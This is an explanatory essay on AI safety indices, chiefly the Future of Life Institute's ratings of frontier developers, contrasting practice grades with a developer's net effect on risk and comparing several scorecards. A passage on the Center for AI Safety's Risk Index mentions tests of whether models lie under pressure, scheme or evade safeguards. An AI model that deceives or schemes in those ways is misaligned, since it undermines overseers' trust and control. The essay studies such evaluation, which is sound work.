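# AI safety indices and a developer's net effect on risk

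## Two questions about an AI developer: how it behaves and what difference it makes

AI safety indices are public ratings that grade companies building advanced artificial intelligence on how they handle its dangers. Nonprofits and academic groups publish most of them, for regulators, investors, campaigners and the companies themselves. Graders look at a company's written safety policies, the tests it runs before releasing a model, what it discloses, and who inside the company can stop a launch. This kind of rating is a practice-based index, meaning that it scores what a developer does, promises and discloses. It is not designed to measure whether the developer's existence increases or reduces the danger the world faces from AI, which is a separate question.

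The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes a twice-yearly index that is the main example in what follows. The summer edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), touched on both how a developer behaves and what difference it makes. It ranked Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first of nine developers. Before the grading, FLI's staff sent the panel of outside experts an evidence sheet for each subject. In the sheet on existential safety, FLI's name for plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control, the staff wrote that Anthropic had "arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race", meaning the race to build AI that surpasses people at practically everything. Their grounds were that Anthropic had the strongest model at the time, Mythos,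 and was putting weight on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The panel gave no company a higher grade than Anthropic on existential safety.

The contrast grew sharper four months later. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement. Tegmark considers this a central danger, yet his institute's ranking puts Anthropic first.

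This need not be a contradiction. An independent panel that did not include Tegmark awarded the grades and, more importantly, it was answering a different question from his. The grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, and a company can do well on all of these while pushing the whole field forward faster than anyone else. Several graders did describe Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and since they could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, some may have marked both companies down for it. But none of the index's 37 indicators, the individual items of evidence that graders consider, covers how much a company speeds up its rivals.

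### Conduct and net effect

The question about conduct is how carefully a developer works. This includes whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities, whether it acts on the results, and whether employees can safely report problems. An investigator with enough access could answer these questions by studying one company and comparing it with some standard of good practice.

The question about net effect is how the total risk from AI compares with what it would have been had the developer not existed, or had it acted otherwise. As a formula:

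net effect on risk = (risk with the developer) − (risk without it)

Risk here can mean the probability that AI causes a specified catastrophe by a specified date. The result is positive if the developer raises this risk and negative if it lowers it. The second term describes the counterfactual, or what would have happened if the developer had not existed or had not acted as it did.

Both terms of the formula refer to aggregate risk, the risk from every developer's systems taken together. Similarly, the number of people hurt on a town's roads in a year depends on all the drivers and how they react to one another. Anthropic used this reasoning in 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause alone if its safeguards fell behind its models. The promise had been part of its safety framework (a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards). According to the Future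 of Life Institute, the company argued that catastrophic risk depends on several developers at once and that strong measures by one of them could be counterproductive.

Residual risk is a narrower quantity, the risk left from a developer's own systems after its safeguards are counted. Safety frameworks deal mostly with this kind of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes an ideal framework in which a company first states how much risk it will accept, then pairs each warning level of capability with a required level of protection, and shows by modeling why the pairing keeps residual risk below the stated limit. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic argues in numbered claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it expects little harm from the misbehavior it already knows about, and that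 its monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the rest. These claims concern Anthropic's own systems, so a critic can dispute them without knowing anything about other developers, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

An invented example shows how far a developer's residual risk and its net effect can diverge. Suppose two developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, so the aggregate risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%. A third, much more careful developer enters with a residual risk of 1%. Its effect on the aggregate risk depends on how the other two respond.

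| Response of the two rivals | Risk from each rival | Aggregate risk | Net effect of the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 4% | 8.76% | +0.92 points |
| They hurry, and test less | 5% | 10.65% | +2.81 points |
| They copy its safeguards | 3% | 6.85% | −0.99 points |

The newcomer behaves the same way in all three rows, and a perfect practice-based index would give it the same top grade each time, but its net effect differs in size and even in sign. In the second row, about two thirds of the added danger comes from systems that the newcomer did not build.

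Some companies also use a measure called marginal risk, which is easily confused with net effect. The Future of Life Institute notes that under Anthropic's framework, the company may give a large role in its decisions to whether its own systems pose less risk than other AI systems do. In the example, the newcomer passes that test easily, with a risk of 1% against 3% or more for its rivals, even in the row where its arrival does the most damage. The comparison takes the rivals' systems as given, whereas net effect includes how the developer has influenced those systems.

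### How one developer changes the others

The main way a careful developer might make the world more dangerous is by speeding up AI development. The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given time. It advances when someone builds a more capable model, so a developer that was at the frontier last year can fall behind without having slowed down. FLI uses the frontier to decide which companies to grade, relying mainly on a public leaderboard of model capability, but it does not use a company's place on that leaderboard as an indicator when grading it.

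Acceleration means making more capable AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would, either directly or by pushing competitors to move faster. On a street where every shop opens at nine, one shop might start opening at eight, and the others might lose customers and follow. The first shop would then have caused every shop on the street to open an hour earlier. Its effect would have been much smaller if no other shop had followed, or if another shop had been about to open early that week anyway.

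In AI, followers may not need the commercial push, because knowledge spreads from the leader to its competitors. Lawfare argues that the race metaphor is misleading for this reason, since competitors often catch up sooner when the leader speeds up, instead of falling behind. Google developed the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A developer that intends only to stay ahead can therefore cause everyone else, including the least careful, to have dangerous systems sooner. How much that matters depends on what people would have done with the extra time, so acceleration is only one possible contribution to net effect. A developer can accelerate the field and still lower aggregate risk if its safeguards or research spread widely enough to outweigh the lost time.

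### The world that nobody can observe

Anthropic's net effect on risk is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Medical researchers face the same problem with a single patient, who either takes a drug or does not, so they give the drug to one large group and a placebo to another. That method does not work here because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and watch one another's releases. No company unaffected by Anthropic could serve as the placebo group. Any estimate of net effect therefore depends on assumptions about what people would have done, and two well-informed people can disagree about those assumptions while agreeing on every recorded fact.

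They may also mean different things by "without the developer". It could mean that nobody founded the company, in which case its researchers, its investors' money and its customers would have gone elsewhere, perhaps to a less careful rival. It could mean that the company exists but stays behind the frontier, studying models that others have already released. Or it could mean that the company stops work tomorrow. The answer can depend on the comparison. For example, someone could think that founding a company raised the risk and that closing it now would raise it further, because its rivals would keep the speed they had gained and no longer face a careful competitor. Many arguments about whether a developer is "good for safety" stall because one side has the first comparison in mind and the other has the third.

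Anthropic's reason for working at the frontier is a claim about what would happen if it didn't. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from the company said its staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. If the theory is right, holding back would leave the lead to a less responsible developer. If it is wrong, or if Anthropic's racing makes its rivals less responsible, the same conduct does harm. The researcher thought Anthropic's staff grasped the stakes better than OpenAI's, but still judged that neither company was acting responsibly.

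### Four things a rating can score

"Practice" covers four kinds of evidence about an AI developer: its stated policies, its implemented processes, the measured outcomes of its own products, and its effects on everyone else. Similarly, a restaurant inspector could read the hygiene rules posted in the kitchen, watch whether the cooks wash their hands, or count the customers who fall ill. She could also ask whether the restaurant's arrival led others on the street to clean up or cut corners, although inspectors don't do this.

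Stated policies are the easiest to score because the documents are public. Stelling and colleagues scored only these policies, using 65 criteria to check which commitments appeared in twelve companies' safety frameworks. They list as a limitation that a company's written commitments may not reflect what it does.

Processes are what the company carries out. FLI devotes one of its six domains (a domain is a group of indicators that receives one grade) to "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", such as tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers before release. Policy and process can differ a good deal. FLI's reviewers thought Meta's written rules for protecting whistleblowers looked reasonable, but marked the company down because it was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Outsiders seldom see such differences so clearly. *Do AI Companies Make Good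 on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) surveys several scorecards of AI companies and finds that all of them are limited by a lack of transparency about what happens inside the firms, so a process score often reflects what a company chose to disclose.

Measured outcomes describe how the developer's own products behave. They include results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), how well safeguards hold up under attack, and the record of incidents that harmed people. The Future of Life Institute treats benchmark results as a minimum because they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots or the erosion of users' ability to think for themselves. Even a complete record would cover only one company's products. It could also show no problems until the day of a catastrophe, the event that most concerns the people who compile these indices.

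A developer can affect everyone else by changing how fast rivals move, which safeguards they copy, what laws pass, and how much governments and the public know. Some of FLI's indicators relate to these effects. The graders consider whether a company supports outside safety research and what positions it takes on AI legislation, but they credit the activity without estimating whether it caused a law to pass or a rival to change course. In Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei makes a similar distinction between areas where the company directly controls the outcome and areas where it can succeed only by working with other people, organizations and governments. One of the report's five goals is that AI safety become "a universal practice backstopped by law", which no company can bring about by behaving well on its own.

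A developer's net effect on risk combines its residual risk with its effects on everyone else. Policies and processes affect the total only through these two components, and existing scorecards almost entirely omit the developer's effects on others.

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about how to rate developers. Some would rate practices, because outsiders can check at least part of them and a company can improve them within a year. Others distrust practice rankings altogether, arguing that a high rank gives cover to a company that is racing. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". A third proposal keeps the practice scores but weights them by how capable a developer's models are and how widely people use them, so that a lapse lowers a frontier developer's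 score more than that of a developer far behind. The most ambitious proposal is to rate impact directly by estimating how much a developer raises or lowers risk, or at least which of the two it does.

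## Why the top-ranked developer still gets near-failing grades

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the FLI index, yet it has never scored above a C+ overall or above a D+ on existential safety. The grades measure each company against a fixed standard, so a company can rank above all the others and still get a low grade.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) meant its grades to be absolute. For the first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), it gave panelists a written scale for each domain and told them not to score companies merely against each other. For risk assessment, an A meant that a company understood all the risks of its systems in detail and that outsiders had verified this. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, a D meant assessments too weak to show how large the risks were, and an F meant no serious engagement. Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade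 in that domain.

Ranks and grades can move in opposite directions. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Alibaba Cloud climbed from eighth place to sixth while its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. It rose only because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek, which had been ahead of it, fell further.

### Four editions of grades

| Edition | Companies | Anthropic overall | Second place | Anthropic on existential safety | Best existential safety grade |
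|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C (2.13) | Google DeepMind, D+ (1.55) | D+ | D+ (Anthropic) |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | C+ (2.64) | OpenAI, C (2.10) | D | D (Anthropic) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | OpenAI, C+ (2.31) | D | D (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | OpenAI, C (2.28) | D+ | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |

The best existential safety grade in the industry has stayed between D and D+ for nineteen months. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers for the latest edition found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies. These companies scored above the rest only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

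Anthropic's overall score rose most between the first two editions, from 2.13 to 2.64, although its existential safety grade fell. Its transparency grade rose from D+ to A- and its governance grade from C+ to A-, and these two gains more than account for the overall increase. By the second edition, the Future of Life Institute had replaced many of the indicators and moved lobbying from the transparency domain to governance, so some of the increase may reflect changes to the index.

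Smaller changes in a grade mean even less, because they can come from changes in the panel. Two panelists left and one joined before the Summer 2026 edition, which could by itself turn a D into a D+. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because FLI keeps each panelist's grades confidential.

### What averaging does to a weak domain

FLI's overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a high grade in one domain makes up for a low grade in another. In Summer 2026 Anthropic received a B+, worth 3.3 points, for information sharing, which includes publishing the standing instructions that steer a developer's models, signing international codes and answering the survey that FLI sends to companies. It received a D+, worth 1.3 points, for existential safety. The average of the two is 2.3, a C+, which is also Anthropic's overall grade.

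If the panel had given Anthropic an F in existential safety, which counts as zero, its overall score would have dropped from 2.66 to about 2.4. Anthropic would have kept its C+ and still ranked ahead of OpenAI, which scored 2.28.

Averaging can also lift a low-ranked company out of the failing range. In the 2024 edition, xAI scored zero for risk assessment and 0.35 for existential safety, but 2.23 for transparency, partly because it had supported a California AI safety bill. Transparency accounted for half of xAI's points. Without it, the company's average would have been 0.45, an F, instead of 0.75, a D-.

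Strengths can also offset weaknesses within a single domain, because each panelist decides how much each indicator counts. One reviewer wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's previous edition to B-. The panel judged the new framework the most detailed in the industry and credited its provisions for outside review, which may have outweighed the retreat.

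There are still reasons to average the grades. Existential safety concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so its grades depend more on the graders' forecasts than grades for whistleblower policies do. A reader who thinks such systems are far off may find one sixth of the total too much weight for existential safety, while one who expects them within a few years will find it far too little.

### Changing the weights

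Suppose that existential safety counted for half of the total and the other five domains shared the rest equally. In Summer 2026 Anthropic's grades in those five were C+ for risk assessment, B- for current harms, B- for safety frameworks, B for governance and B+ for information sharing. From these letter grades and its D+ on existential safety, its score would be:

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.1 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) = 2.05

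A stricter rule would take a company's lowest domain grade as its overall grade, so that no strength elsewhere could compensate.

| Developer | Published score | Equal weights, from letters | Half the weight on existential safety | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.55 | 2.05 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.10 | 1.78 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 1.95 | 1.57 | D |

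Under the lowest-grade rule, each of the other six companies would get an F.

The recomputed figures are approximate and run slightly low because they use FLI's letter grades for each domain, which are rounded down. FLI calculates its published scores from the panel's unrounded grades. In 2024, when it printed both the unrounded grades and the letters, a 2.67 appeared as a C+ (2.3) although a B- (2.7) was much closer. The rounding doesn't change the order at the top, because the letters and the published overall scores together imply that with half the weight on existential safety, Anthropic would have at least 2.11 and OpenAI at most 2.05.

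Both rules lower the grades, but Anthropic stays first under one and ties with OpenAI under the other. Few other weightings would put another company first, since Anthropic had the highest score in five of the six domains, including existential safety. OpenAI led only on risk assessment, where both companies got a C+. If the other five domains were weighted equally, risk assessment would have to make up more than half of the total for OpenAI to come first, even if its lead there was as wide as two C+ grades allow.

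The top of the ranking would change clearly only if FLI added something it does not yet measure, such as a developer's effect on its rivals, and gave it substantial weight. If FLI added this as a seventh domain and weighted all seven equally, OpenAI would have to beat Anthropic on it by about 2.3 points, the distance from an F to a C+, to draw level overall. If the new domain made up half of the total, a lead of about 0.4 points would be enough, little more than one step on the grading scale. Critics who want the ranking to reflect acceleration therefore have to justify how much weight they give it as well as how they measure it.

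### First place or C+

From the start, some journalists covering the index have led with the winner and others with the low grades. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists two early headlines. *TIME* ran "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" on December 12, 2024, and *IEEE Spectrum* reported the next day that leading AI companies "Get Lousy Grades on Safety". FLI's own press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), had "significant gaps" in its headline and named no winner in its text.

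A year later, the low grades dominated the coverage. On December 3, Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) explained that Anthropic's D meant it had no adequate strategy against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Two days later, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) led with the companies that did worst on existential safety. On December 7, the *Los Angeles Times* ran *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts* (Lee, 2025), with a line under the headline about two local companies getting the highest marks.

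Coverage of the Summer 2026 edition was more mixed. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story of July 8, put the industry's failure in the headline and Anthropic's first place in the summary. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opened by saying that Anthropic had "eclipsed its competitors", whereas eWeek's headline for technology buyers, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), didn't mention Anthropic.

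The description of Anthropic's rank that least matched its grade appeared in a July 9 newsletter. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts", to contrast this with reports that its technology had played a part in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. But the experts had compared the practices of nine companies and found all nine inadequate, so ranking Anthropic first did not mean they considered it safe.

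The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports both the top rank and the low grade, in varying order. In its July 2025 newsletter, FLI reported that Anthropic had the highest grade, "though still just a C+". On its web page for the Summer 2026 edition, FLI begins the key findings with the three companies that "stay on top" and then covers the failings.

A company can advertise first place much more easily than a C+. In 2026, one panelist warned of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Anthropic's critics respond to its safety branding by judging the company in absolute terms. On November 18, 2026, ahead of the company's stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced under the headline *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* that it had signed *The MisAnthropic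 Statement*.

Mistral, which came last in 2026, told Axios that FLI's approach penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify, even though their customers can build in the safety controls they need.

The leading companies have begun to cooperate with FLI's survey. In 2024 OpenAI declined to take part, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published. All four completed it in 2026. Tegmark told Axios that the level of participation "shows that they care". Answering the survey is itself one of the indicators, so participation suggests at least that the companies care about their scores.

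### Ranks or pass marks

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who sat on the first panel, gave the main argument for comparing companies in public. As Hardin quotes him, such an index can highlight good practices and encourage competitors to adopt them. Whistleblower policies may be an example. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published its policy in full, and FLI urged the others to do the same. Anthropic promised to publish its policy by December and had done so by the following summer. FLI's comparison may have contributed to that decision, though Anthropic could have had other reasons.

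Ranks also depend less than grades on how strict the graders are. Axios noted that FLI's panel includes several researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. If they marked every company a full grade too low, the grades would be wrong but the order would stay the same. An engineer choosing between job offers from two of the companies would still have the order, which is what they need for that choice.

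A ranking only compares developers with one another, so it cannot show that the whole industry is getting worse. By Summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, but the top three ranked in the same order as before.

A pass mark deals with this problem and also stops a company from offsetting one dangerous weakness with strengths elsewhere. A driving examiner, for example, fails a candidate who runs a red light even if she parks well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has served on all four panels, said in 2024 that nothing the companies were doing provided "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety", and that the current way of building AI might never allow one. If the pass mark were as demanding as such a guarantee, every developer would fail, and the differences between their grades would matter little.

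FLI also leans toward a minimum standard in its reports, though a more modest one. In 2025 it blamed the widening gap between companies on the lack of a common regulatory floor, and found that practices fell below emerging standards such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In the 2026 edition, it concludes that the industry needs "a floor of practice" and outside verification.

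The pass mark is hard to set. On the Summer 2026 grades for existential safety, a pass mark of C would fail all nine companies, D+ would pass Anthropic and OpenAI, and D would also pass Google DeepMind. A test that everyone fails does not distinguish a company with a large safety research program from one with none, and it gives either company little reason to make small improvements. If some companies pass, they can present the result as a certificate of safety, which would mislead the public more than a C+ does.

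FLI could rank only the companies that meet a minimum grade in every domain, or print each company's lowest grade beside its average. With the second change, Anthropic's entry would read "C+ overall, D+ on existential safety", and headline writers would find it harder to call Anthropic the safest AI company in the world.

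## The case for rating practices, and the ratings that do so

Publishers of these ratings think practices are worth grading because an outsider can observe a practice, trace it to one company and expect that company to change it. The Future of Life Institute presents its index as a counterweight to competition, which may reward profits over safety. The index makes companies' safety practices easy to compare, and the institute hopes that companies near the bottom will worry about their reputations.

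A developer's practices leave evidence that outsiders can check. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani) describes an index of how much say affected people have over AI, which credits only practices that leave a public, dated trace and have consequences. A public consultation counts if the company published what it did with the responses, but a general feedback form does not. With rules like these, two people reading the same documents mostly reach the same score. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), two team members independently scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no items and agreed 89.4% of the time. Nobody could expect two scorers to agree that often about what the world would look like without Anthropic.

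A company can also learn what to fix from a rating of its practices. In an assessment of safety frameworks done at the research group SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored each company on each criterion, 780 scores in all, and published every score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. OpenAI scored 90% on having a committee that advises management on risk and 0% on having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 10% and 75%. Each company could copy the other's arrangement, and neither could easily argue that it is impractical at an AI developer. A company that took the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

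Lawmakers can use the same tables to choose minimum requirements. For example, none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so legislators can see that voluntary promises have not secured this protection. Wan and colleagues report that policymakers used the first edition of their index, from 2023, in the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and in a bill in the US Congress.

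Rating a developer's practices doesn't require guessing what would have happened without the developer. People who disagree about whether Anthropic's founding was good or bad can still agree on whether the company has an internal audit function. Defenders can add that practice ratings may improve a developer's net effect, because rivals can copy only the safeguards they can see. In the invented example of three developers, the careful newcomer lowered the total risk only when its rivals copied its safeguards.

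The argument shows that outsiders can grade practices fairly reliably. It doesn't show whether companies with better grades do less harm, which depends on whether the graders chose practices that work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. A company could define the level of capability at which extra safeguards start, score well for doing so, and set the level too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company could also break its commitments. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

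### What the other ratings score

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the company. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%. The report discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework.

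The scores are low partly because AI companies have had only a few years to meet a standard that airlines developed over decades. Even so, some of the gaps are striking. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. The scores are also dated. Anthropic's is based on its May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

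No criterion in this assessment measures how fast a developer pushes the field or how large its operations are. The closest one covers whether a company monitors changes in the risk around it, such as attackers becoming more capable. Google DeepMind scored highest on it, at 50%, partly because it considers its own progress in speeding up AI research. But companies earn credit for watching for such changes whether or not they are causing them. The criterion also carries only about half a percent of the total weight.

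The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates disclosure by developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which people build other products. A developer gets one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public. In the 2025 edition, 34 items concern what goes into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which like IBM sell mainly to businesses, followed with 72 and 66, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each.

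Several of these items do concern scale, including the computing power used in the final training run and the number of monthly users. A developer earns the point for publishing the figure, regardless of its size. IBM received full marks on computing for a model that it says cost about $10 million to build, and a company that spent a hundred times as much could have earned the same marks. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in their final training runs, and the developers thought to use the most were the least open about it. The item most closely related to the pace of development gives a point for publishing a roadmap of upcoming models or products, and nine developers earned it. A critic worried about acceleration would see this as rewarding developers for announcing new releases.

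AI Lab Watch was the work of one person. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a rebuilt version of the site, where readers could click from a company's overall percentage through weighted categories to the evidence. Stein-Perlman did not feel great about the numbers and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and much better than any existing substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant.

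Neither version of the site had a category for pace or scale. The original 2024 version favored companies that kept the weights of their most powerful models private. (A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify it.) Keeping weights private limits what rivals can build on, but the criterion was mainly about misuse. Stein-Perlman has not maintained the site since September 2025, so its scores describe companies as they were before several of them rewrote their frameworks. A rating that depends on one unpaid volunteer can end just when its record over time would become useful.

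The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a Risk Index that rates models instead of companies. The center's staff run six tests on each model. The tests measure whether it answers hazardous questions about virology, how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards, how overconfident it is on hard academic questions, whether it lies under pressure, whether it schemes in text-based scenarios, and whether it does harm in text adventure games. The index is the average of the six scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 33.6.

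These are measured outcomes, so the Risk Index is not strictly a practice-based index, but it offers some check on the ones that are. It does not measure pace or scale either. The center ranks models by capability on separate leaderboards and does not combine the results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, led both capability rankings and came ninth on risk.

### Where the ratings agree

Five developers appear in FLI's index and in the two largest other company ratings. The table ranks these five against each other and gives scores where the scales differ from FLI's.

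| Developer | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 (34%) | 1 (46) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 (33%) | 3 (35) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 4 (20%) | 2 (41) |
| Meta | 5 | 4 | 3 (21%) | 4 (31) |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 (16%) | 5 (14) |

Five companies make ten pairs, and any two of these columns put at least eight of those pairs in the same order. Two random orders would match on five, on average. The ratings also agree on some details. Stelling and colleagues put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on identifying risks (32% to 26%) and analyzing them (28% to 21%), but well behind it on governance. In July 2026, FLI's panel, using a different method, similarly rated OpenAI highest on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with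 a wider range of outside testers.

The agreement among these ratings is decent evidence that they reflect something real about how the five companies behave. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the graders read many of the same documents and could share blind spots. By design, none of the ratings measures how a company affects its rivals' pace, so Anthropic's first place in every column is not evidence about acceleration either way.

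Most of the disagreements have a traceable cause. For example, Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the framework assessment, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta described concrete scenarios in which its models could cause a catastrophe and made detailed promises about monitoring them after release, while Google DeepMind hedged many of its promises. AI Lab Watch and FLI also counted things outside the frameworks, such as safety research, and Google DeepMind did better on those.

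Google leads OpenAI in the transparency index because of subjects that have little to do with catastrophe. OpenAI earned 60% of the points for disclosures about risks and 80% of those for disclosures about safeguards in the model, against 20% and 40% for Google. But Google earned a third of the points on how it acquires training data and half of those on access to its models, against 8% and none for OpenAI. A reader who cares mainly about dangerous models would put OpenAI ahead on the same evidence, as FLI does.

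Mushkani's index is the one company rating that puts OpenAI above Anthropic, by 0.32 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. It covers participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability and, like the others, doesn't measure acceleration. The bigger problem is that Mushkani found evidence for only about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic, and the published scores average only those indicators. Mushkani also recommends reporting a range, with every unknown counted first as zero and then as full marks. If the gaps were spread evenly across the four topics, OpenAI's range would run from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78, which is too much overlap to rank one above the other.

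For companies other than the best known, rank depends almost entirely on what a rating covers. IBM leads the transparency index and G42 comes third for its framework, but FLI grades neither. On 16 of the 65 framework criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five in the table. Perhaps the leading developers could learn from these companies. It may also be easier for a company to publish ambitious promises about dangerous models when it is not about to build one.

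### What companies did after publication

The best evidence that publishing a rating improves conduct comes from the 2024 edition of the transparency index. That year the researchers asked developers to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves, and 14 did. According to Wan and colleagues, these developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. For three of them, including AI21 Labs and Writer, the new disclosures accounted for about half of their points. The link between rating and conduct is unusually direct here because the companies released the information in reports they wrote for the index.

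In response to the 2025 transparency index, some developers also disclosed for the first time how they protect model weights from theft. An earlier study of companies' promises to the White House found that 11 of 16 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the index, 8 of 13 developers had disclosed such measures. The two groups of companies differ, so comparing these figures does not measure the size of the index's effect.

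These are changes in what companies tell the public, and changes in their conduct are harder to find and attribute. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had urged companies to do so, but as of December 2025 FLI still found major gaps in such policies among the five companies below the top three. It also reported encouraging signs in that group, where Meta had a new safety framework and the Chinese company Z.ai said it was working on a plan for existential risk.

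Meta then rose from sixth place to fourth by July 2026. It gained one place because xAI fell below it and the other by overtaking Z.ai. Meta had also answered FLI's survey, which itself earns credit. The rise is consistent with a company responding to a bad grade, although Meta had other reasons to write a framework.

xAI went the other way. In December 2025 it ranked fourth, in an edition for which five of the eight companies had answered the survey, as Fortune (2025) reported. It has since withdrawn from the survey, and in July 2026 it came seventh. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives its score as 0.65, an F. Reputational pressure works on companies that mind looking bad, and a company that doesn't can simply stop answering. The transparency index lost participants too, from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. One company that declined said it did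 not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the index changed. For 2025 the researchers wrote 55 new items, left only 9 unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. But 7 of the 9 developers scored in both years lost points, and some of them clearly became less transparent. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025, although it took part in both years. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 models. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

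Over the same year, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72. IBM gave almost all its answers in the format of the researchers' examples. Both companies sell to businesses, whose lawyers and engineers have their own reasons to ask what is in a model, so a rating seems to work best on companies whose customers already want what it measures.

The five large American developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, rank next to one another in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one. If so, a ranking can push the lowest-ranked companies to improve if they care about it, but does little to improve the leaders.

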